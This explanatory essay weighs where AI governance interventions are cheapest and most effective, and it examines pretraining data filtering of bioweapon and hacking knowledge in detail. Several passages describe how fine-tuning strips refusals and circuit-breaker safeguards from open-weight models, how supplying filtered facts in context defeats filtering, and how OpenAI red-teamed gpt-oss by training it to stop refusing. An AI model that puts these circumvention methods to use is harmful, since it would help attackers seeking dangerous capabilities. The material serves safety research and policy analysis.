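# Where in an AI model's development governance is cheapest and most effective

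## What each stage of building a model costs and reveals

AI governance covers the rules, tests and decisions that companies, regulators and governments use to try to keep AI systems from doing harm. Much of it concerns large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. A small number of companies build these models over many months, in a fairly fixed order. They select data, train a model on it, train that model further towards the behaviour they want, use it in-house, and release it to some or all of their customers. Someone could intervene at any of these stages, but the stages differ in how much that person would know about the model, how much money the company would already have spent, and how much of the harm could still be prevented.

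### From raw data to daily use

A company begins by gathering text, code and images, much of it from the web, and deciding what to leave out. The model can't be tested because it doesn't exist yet, so any judgement about its danger is a forecast based on what the data contain, how smaller experimental models have behaved, and the planned size of the training run. Developers know that size early enough for the EU to require notice of it.

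The company has the most control over training data, but lawmakers can also regulate the firms that sell or label it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, find this attractive because problems have not yet spread across products and because a few large firms dominate data brokerage and labelling. They also warn that a developer can buy from an offshore broker, and that a legal definition of "data supplier" may miss web scrapers or burden Wikipedia. Before training starts, a developer can reverse a bad decision about data by editing the dataset. Afterwards, the data have left traces throughout the model, and the only sure way to remove them is to train again. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum destroy algorithms that it had trained on deceptively obtained photographs.

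The next stage is pretraining, the first and usually the longest training run, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole body of data. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it. Some laws attach duties to models above a certain amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set one at 10^26 FLOP.

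During the training run, the company regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) mentions that runs routinely fail partway and restart from an earlier checkpoint. A pause for safety can therefore use the same process. It delays the run and leaves chips idle, but preserves the work up to the last checkpoint. The company could stop a run, as could the firms that rent it chips or a government with power over those firms.

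Engineers can test a checkpoint, but the results are partial because later training can add a great deal of ability. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. Evaluators testing the model at the end of pretraining would have had to predict all of those gains. Total training compute would not have given them much warning either, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing and spending, found that GPT-5 took less of it than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

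Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the older standard view put post-training at roughly 1% of a model's training compute, while industry observers in mid-2025 estimated 10 to 20%, with many expecting the share to rise. The company also adds most of its safeguards around this time. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it may build a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

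After post-training, a capability evaluation (a test of whether the model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack) measures something close to the product customers will get. Many companies have published safety frameworks, which are rules for what safeguards to apply, or whether to halt, depending on the test results. If the results are bad, the company can go back to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat only the post-training, but this becomes more expensive as post-training takes up a larger share of the work.

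Before releasing a model, or instead of releasing it, a company may use it internally, including for AI research. Internal use adds little cost and benefits the company immediately. Staff see how the model behaves on real work, which no test fully reproduces, while outsiders see only what the company chooses or is obliged to report. The company can switch the model off immediately, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose model largely automates the discovery of a better design for AI systems. If the developer deleted that model, it could still use the design in its next one.

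A developer can release a model to a limited group first or make it generally available straight away. Spending then shifts towards the chips that answer customers' requests, and revenue starts to come in. Many more people can intervene: businesses that build products on the model, platforms that carry its output, courts, and regulators who could not see inside the laboratory. They also have better evidence. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator who certified a model before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented.

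How much anyone can undo after release depends mostly on where the weights are. A company that keeps them on its own servers can add a classifier, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, took the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on code-heavy data, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Kimi's developer could not have recalled the weights halfway through. Even a model kept on a company's servers can be partly copied through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose.

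### Sunk cost and the pressure of a finished model

An intervention is cheap if four costs are low: running the check, the work thrown away if the check raises an alarm, the delay, and the damage caused by a false alarm. Its effectiveness is the chance that it catches a dangerous model, multiplied by the share of the harm that someone can still prevent. Both factors have to be large, because an intervention prevents no harm if it detects the danger after the damage is done, or if the people with the power to act can't tell which model is dangerous.

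Money already spent on a model is a sunk cost. It is gone whatever the developer decides next, so not wanting to waste it is a bad reason to finish a training run or release the model.

Cancelling a model late is still expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will cost $500 million to train and will then earn $600 million. A company that cancels before training gives up the $100 million profit. If it cancels on the last day of training, it gives up $600 million, because it has already spent the $500 million. The company is right to be more reluctant on the last day, because it should compare future income with future costs, and few costs remain. It should still hold the model back if the expected harm exceeds $600 million. But the company would bear all of the lost income and might bear little of the harm, much of which would fall on other people.

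It is hard to tell from the price of a training run how much a halt would save, because that run may be only a small part of what a company spends on research computing. Epoch AI distinguishes the final training run, which produces the released model, from the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share at three companies by comparing research computing bills with the probable cost of training the published models. Final runs came to 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. These estimates have wide margins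 of error and cover only three companies. If the pattern is general, cancelling a final run wastes a smaller part of the research budget than people often assume, and the company keeps what it learned from the experiments.

Chip contracts also affect how much a company loses by halting a training run. Anthropic's October prospectus listed between $542 billion and $567 billion in commitments for future computing and infrastructure, some under contracts lasting up to 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A week later, another filing put expected spending above $895 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). A company with such contracts doesn't get its money back when it halts a run, but it can use the chips for another run or to serve customers, so halting early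 may cost it fairly little.

Withholding a finished model, by contrast, is expensive, because the developer keeps paying its bills without income from the model. Anthropic warned investors that it needs significant growth in revenue to meet its obligations, and that its revenue depends mainly on usage, much of it without long-term contracts. In the quarter to September it took in $17 billion and made a net loss of $23.3 billion. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A safety check scheduled for the week before launch therefore has to withstand strong financial pressure to release the model, though none of this proves that Anthropic or anyone else has released a model too soon because of its debts.

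### Putting a value on a check

These considerations fit into one formula for the net value V of making a check at a given stage and acting on an alarm:

V = p·q·R·H − [p·q + (1−p)·f]·K − m

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and q is the chance that the check catches it if it is. H is the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody intervened, and R is the share of that harm that is still preventable. The first term is therefore the harm the check can be expected to avert. The bracket is the chance of an alarm, true or false, where f is the chance that a harmless model sets one off. Acting on an alarm causes a loss of K through discarded work, delay and lost income. Each run of the check costs m.

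The figures in the following table are invented and are only meant to show how the parts interact. Money is in millions of dollars, and p is 0.05 and H is 10,000 throughout.

| Point of the check | q | f | R | K | m | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 20 | 1 | about 144 |
| After training, before release | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 300 | 10 | about 310 |
| After release, on the company's servers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 600 | 5 | about 176 |
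| After release, downloadable weights | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 600 | 5 | about −53 |

The check between training and release averts an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 360. The chance of an alarm is 0.04 for true alarms plus 0.095 for false ones, or 0.135, so the expected cost of alarms is 0.135 × 300 = 40.5. Subtracting that and the 10 for the check leaves a net benefit of 309.5.

The check after training is the most worthwhile, even though acting on it costs fifteen times as much as acting before training, because it is much more informative than the earlier check. An alarm before training raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to only about 6%, since the check flags harmless plans almost as often as harmful ones. An alarm after training raises it to about 30%. An alarm after release raises it to 50%, but by then half the harm has happened or is unavoidable.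 If the model's weights are downloadable, the check after release is just as accurate, but the company can do almost nothing with the result, so it would do better not to pay for the check.

The ranking depends on R, however, and the table is based on the assumption that most of the harm comes from customers. If much of it instead arises before release, through internal use or theft of the weights, perhaps only 0.3 of the harm is still preventable when training ends. The value of a check at that point would then fall from about 310 to about 70, while the value of acting before training would stay at 144. Acting before training ranks first when R at the end of training is below roughly 0.49. If R for a check after release shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.5 to about 0.17, the value of that check falls to about 17.

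The row for checks before training assumes that a $20 million measure (K = 20) prevents all the harm (R = 1). If that were true, it would be better to skip such a poor check and apply the measure to every model. Doing so would be worth 0.05 × 10,000 − 20, or $480 million per model, more than anything in the table. K = 20 can therefore only stand for a modest change of plan, such as a different selection of data, because cancelling the model would cost far more. Experiments would have to show whether such a change prevents all the harm. Good tests are more useful later on, when acting is expensive. Holding back every finished model at $300 million each would be worth $150 million per model, half as much as checking first.

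The formula accounts for reversibility, meaning how far people can later undo a decision or the harm it allows, through R, which varies by type of harm as well as by stage. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that voters cannot take back a manipulated election, and that an attack on critical infrastructure may be over before anyone can respond. A biased lending system does damage slowly, which leaves more time to notice and correct it. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore favour prevention where harm is fast or permanent, but prevention requires somebody to predict the harm, and they will often predict too broadly.

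R also depends on competitors. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that any ability appearing in the most advanced models is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Stopping one model may therefore only delay the harm. The delay has some value if defenders use the time, but it means R is below 1 even for a perfect decision made on the first day.

### Where the rules concentrate

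Lawmakers have so far paid most attention to the later stages. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues the risks of AI, used a language model to classify laws, regulations and other governance documents by which of the OECD's six stages of an AI system's life they cover, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment, operation and monitoring, and less often with collecting and processing data. The researchers interpret this as a preference for control after the fact, and recommend more attention to risks at the data stage.

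*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a notice of the April update from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the collection at over 1,000 documents. The evidence that a language model classifies them correctly is limited. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents for the pilot.

Even if the counts are right, they do not show that lawmakers are focusing on the wrong stages. Many of these documents deal with ordinary systems for hiring, lending or policing, where the danger depends on the use and a regulator can often correct a mistake. Late intervention has a high R in such cases. It is more worrying that the documents tend to neglect the risks specific to the most powerful models or to tie those risks to only a few stages. The OECD's scheme also has no separate stage for a company's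 own use of a model before release, so a count by its stages could hardly reveal a gap there.

### Governing models or governing their uses

An older dispute is whether the law should regulate models at all. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in the answer because it invests in AI companies, wants lawmakers to regulate the use of models but not their development. It compares models to hammers, since the law punishes people who injure others with a hammer but has no special code for making hammers. The firm argues that rules on development would burden small developers without changing the liability of people who commit fraud. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), adds that developers of general-purpose models can't guarantee harmless use, just as makers of web browsers and word processors can't. Howard warns that if creators are liable, only big businesses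 with legal teams will create such tools, and would instead regulate high-risk applications such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

The usual reply is that this same generality makes it impossible to police a model's uses one by one, because nobody can list them all. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, called that approach a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks, some of which come "irreducibly" from the model. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks the case for regulating models has grown stronger since 2024, when the Labour Party promised Britain binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models. The case then relied on abilities that models might one day have, and Ritchie argues that they now have them.

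The two camps are partly talking about different harms. The hammer comparison works when a court can reach the culprit and money can repair the loss. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability deters poorly when the defendant cannot pay for the damage, and that ordinary enforcement works poorly against foreign governments and anonymous attackers. In those cases, a rule that applies only when the model is used has a low R and a large H. Rules on models, however, are blunt. A model's knowledge of virology can help someone build a weapon or develop a vaccine faster, and nobody knows before release who will be asking. A rule on uses can forbid the weapon work and allow the vaccine work, but only if someone monitors the uses, which is hard at scale.

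An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues against choosing which stage of development to govern before identifying the harm. It agrees with many of the critics of model-centred rules, but its main objection is that safety work starts with a component, usually the model, and reasons forward to possible harm. It proposes starting with the harm and intervening wherever that would reduce it, whether in a dataset, a model, an organisation's procedures or the training of professionals. It cites as an analogy New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences although weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. In the formula, a check can have an excellent q for a hazardous ability and still prevent little harm if R was small for reasons outside the model. The essay's advice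 is harder to follow for harms that have not happened yet, because nobody can trace their causes backwards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. They doubt that rules on uses spare developers, since customers who face heavy compliance costs buy less AI. They doubt even more that training compute will keep identifying dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released shortly before the veto of SB 1047, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They propose that a developer's duties begin when its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passes a set amount. Such a rule could cover data selection, internal use and the protection of trade secrets, all of which happen before there is a released model or a use to regulate. But a small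 firm could produce something dangerous by post-training someone else's open-weight model and still spend far less than the threshold.

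## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing dangerous documents before training reduces the risk from the finished model, whoever ends up controlling it, because a model can't pass on what it never learned. With the invented figures used earlier, changing the data costs $20 million per model and the expected harm is $500 million, so the change would pay for itself if it prevented 4% of that harm.

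It is hard to measure how much a filter prevents, because researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. Few groups outside the large companies can afford to do this. The companies could do it easily, but Stella Biderman of the non-profit research group EleutherAI complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that they reveal very little about how they train their models, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks.

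### A cheap filter in two stages

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) is the main public study. Biderman's group carried it out with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The researchers tried to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves.

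The researchers' main training set held about 410 million web documents, too many for people to read and expensive for a large language model to read. So they first used a simple program to search every document for terms on a blocklist, 6,178 scientific terms that a language model had extracted from papers on threat-related biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data at almost no cost. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to recognise threat-related biology.

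On one set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The classifier then recovers some of the harmless documents that the blocklist flagged.

Building and running both stages of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model (2.62 × 10^20 operations, compared with 3.14 × 10^22). About 70% of the filter's share went into preparing the classifier, which a developer does only once. The percentage should also be smaller for larger models, because training on a document takes more computation as the model grows, while checking the document takes the same amount. The filter also relied on documents that experts had already sorted for WMDP, a project that cost more than $200,000.

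### How much the filtered models knew

The researchers then trained several models of identical design, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a main phase and 50 billion in a final phase with a larger proportion of science. The researchers replaced any text the filter removed with other text, so every model was trained on the same amount. Each run took about five days on 128 chips, and a $476,000 contract covered all of the pretraining.

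Measuring what a model knows is hard because models are good at guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version of the test that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

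| Filter | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, answers scored separately | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist alone in both phases | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist alone in the main phase, blocklist and classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
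| Blocklist and classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

On the harder test, which scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, but "deep ignorance" fits the results on the harder test better.

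Filtering did little damage to general knowledge. Using the blocklist alone throughout cut the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the final phase recovered nearly all of that loss. The overall average rose from 56.1 to 57.9, but this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of the gain came from a single reading comprehension test. The scores may also miss a real loss. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their measure of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with the threat test. A filtered model is presumably worse at legitimate virology too, which would matter to someone working on vaccines.

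### Resistance to tampering

The case for filtering is strongest when an attacker has the model's weights. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker can recover it with a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed earlier safeguards of this kind in several hundred steps or fewer, each a small update to the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models recovered some of the missing knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers added circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This is a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. A small amount of tampering undid it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough, so a business that adapted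 such a model for an innocent purpose could remove the safeguard by accident. The filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from Wikipedia text.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They argue that attackers would be short of good data rather than computing power, since most wouldn't have the kind of ready-made collection of expert-selected papers that the researchers had. In *Deep Ignorance*, an article about the study for general readers, EleutherAI therefore claims "tamper-resistance" rather than robustness, and hopes this resistance is enough against people who lack data. It would be less of an obstacle to a government laboratory.

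Filtering also does little to stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, because it disrupts the model's use of the information whatever its source. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

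A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could make use of the same weakness. It could train a filtered model, store the sensitive biology information in a separate library, and give the model access to the library only when a vetted researcher is using the model.

Two other results suggest limits to filtering. The researchers also added documents full of false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the filtered models' scores on the threat test. When other groups filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in only a few documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which require no particular facts. If so, filtering may help against weapons but do nothing to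 stop a model from deceiving its users.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, including the guessable ones, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 46% of the lead. The models and data differ too much for a strict comparison, but both studies found that filtering reduced accuracy on questions about dangerous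 knowledge. Anthropic's unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

OpenAI's result was less encouraging. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, on filtered data and also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but it did about as well. They concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

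The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of those documents will probably still learn most of the facts. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, was designed to catch nearly everything. OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled. The models in the other two studies differed only in their data, but gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products. If gpt-oss was better at biology for some other reason, that would have hidden the filter's effect.

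A more worrying explanation is that gpt-oss reasons much better than the small models in the other studies. Some of OpenAI's biology tests involve finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and a model that reasons well may need fewer memorised facts to do that. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and test them on harder tasks. Little work of this kind exists. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes data filtering as mostly neglected beyond a few promising results.

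### Whether better reasoning defeats a filter

The lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance* now expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models become more capable (O'Brien, 2026, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). On the same page of the forum LessWrong, a reader had explained in 2025 how this might happen. A model that knows enough physics and chemistry might work out the filtered knowledge from general principles. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the physics and chemistry too, or make the model worse at solving problems, and either would ruin the product. The reader admitted that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention, but they have improved since.

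How soon the objection applies probably depends on the subject. Much of practical biology consists of experimental results that nobody could have derived from a textbook, so a model trained without them would need a laboratory, or a person who has one, to recover them. With software, a model can write a program, run it, see what went wrong and try again within seconds, and much of the skill needed to break into a program is also used to fix it. A filter would therefore probably stay effective longer against biological weapons than against hacking. In 2025, O'Brien also thought it might be hard to remove offensive hacking knowledge without harming a model's ordinary programming ability, though he added that he had once expected the same of biology.

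### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data of a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks because it planned to let anyone download the weights. In the company's tests on its own set of real software flaws, the released model exploited 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

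So the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that will hardly hinder an attacker who can try many targets. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on Moonshot's announcement, Maier (2026) calls the comparison rare and useful but the effect modest, and points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download.

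Part of the reason may be that Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in a middle phase of training, between the main pretraining run and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The model still became very good at hacking, as one would expect if the skill comes largely from programming. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would do if a developer applied it from the first day of training.

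Filtering late makes the filter's effect cheaper to measure, because the filtered and unfiltered versions can share the same pretraining. A company that filters from the start has to pay for a second pretraining run to find out what the filter did. Maier suggests that others could ask every developer for this comparison, which would be fairly easy to provide for those that filter late.

Moonshot seems to have given up little commercially. By its own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Comparing the model with and without the reduction in hacking ability on ordinary coding tasks would measure any loss in performance directly. The company also got good publicity when the Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista,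 2026) led with the reduction.

The cuts look more useful when K3.1 Pro is compared with what attackers could already get. V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test of exploiting flaws. K3.1 Pro scored about five points lower, and would have scored about five points higher without the cuts. If these figures are right, releasing it adds little to what a hacker could do with open models. But Moonshot ran the test itself, and the lower score applies to the model as released. An attacker can put security material back by fine-tuning, and the version trained without the cuts shows that the same underlying model can reach at least 90.5%.

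### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Moonshot AI announced that it would publish the weights by November 4. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies can run on other people's machines without contacting the developer, so it can't switch them off, see what anyone asks, or make anyone install a safer version. Even if it deletes the files from its own site, people who have them can still share them. A classifier doesn't help either, because anyone with a downloaded copy can leave it out.

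Training data matters so much to an open-weight developer because anyone who buys a few hours of computing time can train away the refusals a model learned in post-training. Teaching the model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data is harder. Data selection is therefore the developer's last chance to make a change that is likely to outlast the model's release, though even that change makes misuse more difficult without preventing it.

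The developer can still decide not to publish the weights. Moonshot made K3 available through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. In between, the model was tested by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the most recent leading models at hacking. If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could have withheld the weights. But a developer that discovers a problem at this stage and still wants to publish can only go back and train the model differently.

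Outsiders also have some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, because closed models usually get there first. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the UK institute's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Moonshot puts K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. During that time, companies and governments can see how people misuse the closed models, and defenders can repair some of the flaws those models find. But the gap is shrinking, and the warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The UK institute warns that the hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

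Filtering by one developer helps only until a rival releases an equally capable model without a filter. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of improving K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training on Fable's answers. Distillation would also weaken filtering, since a developer that removed hacking material from its web data could bring some of it back through another model's answers.

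### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They acted as this attacker, training gpt-oss until it almost never refused requests and then training it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The version meant for release scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer, so testing that version alone would have been misleading.

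Even the altered model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly all of the company's biology tests, and o3 was below the level OpenAI calls High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as the altered model on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology, chemistry or hacking, after which OpenAI published the weights.

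This was a much better check than testing whether a model refuses, and it came while OpenAI could still act on the result. But the conclusion holds only as long as its assumptions about attackers do. After the release, attackers will get better fine-tuning methods, data and tools, and will be able to use them on the same weights.

Open models have since become far more capable, and developers still judge them partly by comparison with other models. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what open models could already do. Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and compares K3.1 Pro with closed models. There is a good argument for this approach. Maier reports that Moonshot believes capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But comparison sets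 no upper limit on danger, which can rise year after year even if each release is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, or slightly less dangerous than the best closed model. K3.1 Pro met Moonshot's standard even though it exploited more than twice as many flaws as K3.

### O'Brien's second thoughts

O'Brien wrote in autumn 2026 that he was "somewhat worried" that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. The paper had reported that attackers could get around filtering by fine-tuning the model or giving it the missing information. He thought it should have made this its main message, and explained that filtering can prevent learning but is insufficient for open-weight models. He feared that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

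O'Brien also withdrew his 2025 argument playing down the danger of models that look things up, which was that an attacker who could give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model. He now thinks he was generalising from the chatbots of that summer. He knows how to program, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. Similarly, someone with a pile of relevant papers may get a great deal of help from a model that can read them, plan the work and carry out parts of it. This makes the weakness in the open-book test much more serious than the paper suggested. A robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model from reasoning about dangerous material even when the material is supplied to it, and survive fine-tuning. O'Brien believes that this requires new science and that developers have barely begun to invest in it.

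Some of the replies disputed how much companies rely on filtering. One reader had seen little about it from open-weight developers and asked which of them treated it as robust. Another thought that companies advertising filtered models mostly release poor ones to look open, so the safety of those models hardly matters. Someone cited K3.1 Pro as a model too capable to dismiss, which had made headlines for a curb on hacking although the measured effect was weak. The sceptical reader expected the weights, which Moonshot had not yet published, to be much less impressive than the model in Moonshot's own service. Another person had become more optimistic about filtering.

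The experimental results still hold after O'Brien's correction. Filtered models contain less dangerous knowledge and withstand more tampering than models with safeguards added later. But the correction lowers the value of filtering against a capable attacker. Filtering is still well worth doing for a model that a developer would publish anyway, because it uses under 1% of training compute and stops at least the people with little data or skill. The case for it is weaker if it persuades a developer to publish a model that it would otherwise have kept on its servers, because the developer then gives up every later chance to intervene in exchange for a safeguard that an expert can get around.

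### The price of a wrong filter

Before filtering, someone has to decide which documents are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this question by targeting the knowledge that an existing test measures. A company has to decide for itself, including in subjects where the same paper may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker, and it has to do so before it has a model to test.

If the filter lets too much through, the knowledge ends up in the weights, and methods for making a trained model forget are unreliable. If it removes too much, the developer can try to teach the missing material later, but the tampering experiment suggests this may work poorly. After training on 300 million tokens of the relevant papers, the filtered models had still not caught up with a model trained on such material from the start. The resistance to relearning that hinders an attacker would also hinder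 a developer who wants to restore the virology knowledge. In either case, the only full correction is to fix the data and train again from scratch.

Correcting a filter by retraining a model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* takes five days and costs a modest amount. For a leading company, it could take months and cost a large part of what a final training run does. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, by the estimate given earlier. Moonshot could correct its filter more cheaply by returning to K3 and repeating only the later training, but filtering so late left K3's existing knowledge in place. If a model's weights are already public, retraining produces a better model, but the old one remains available.

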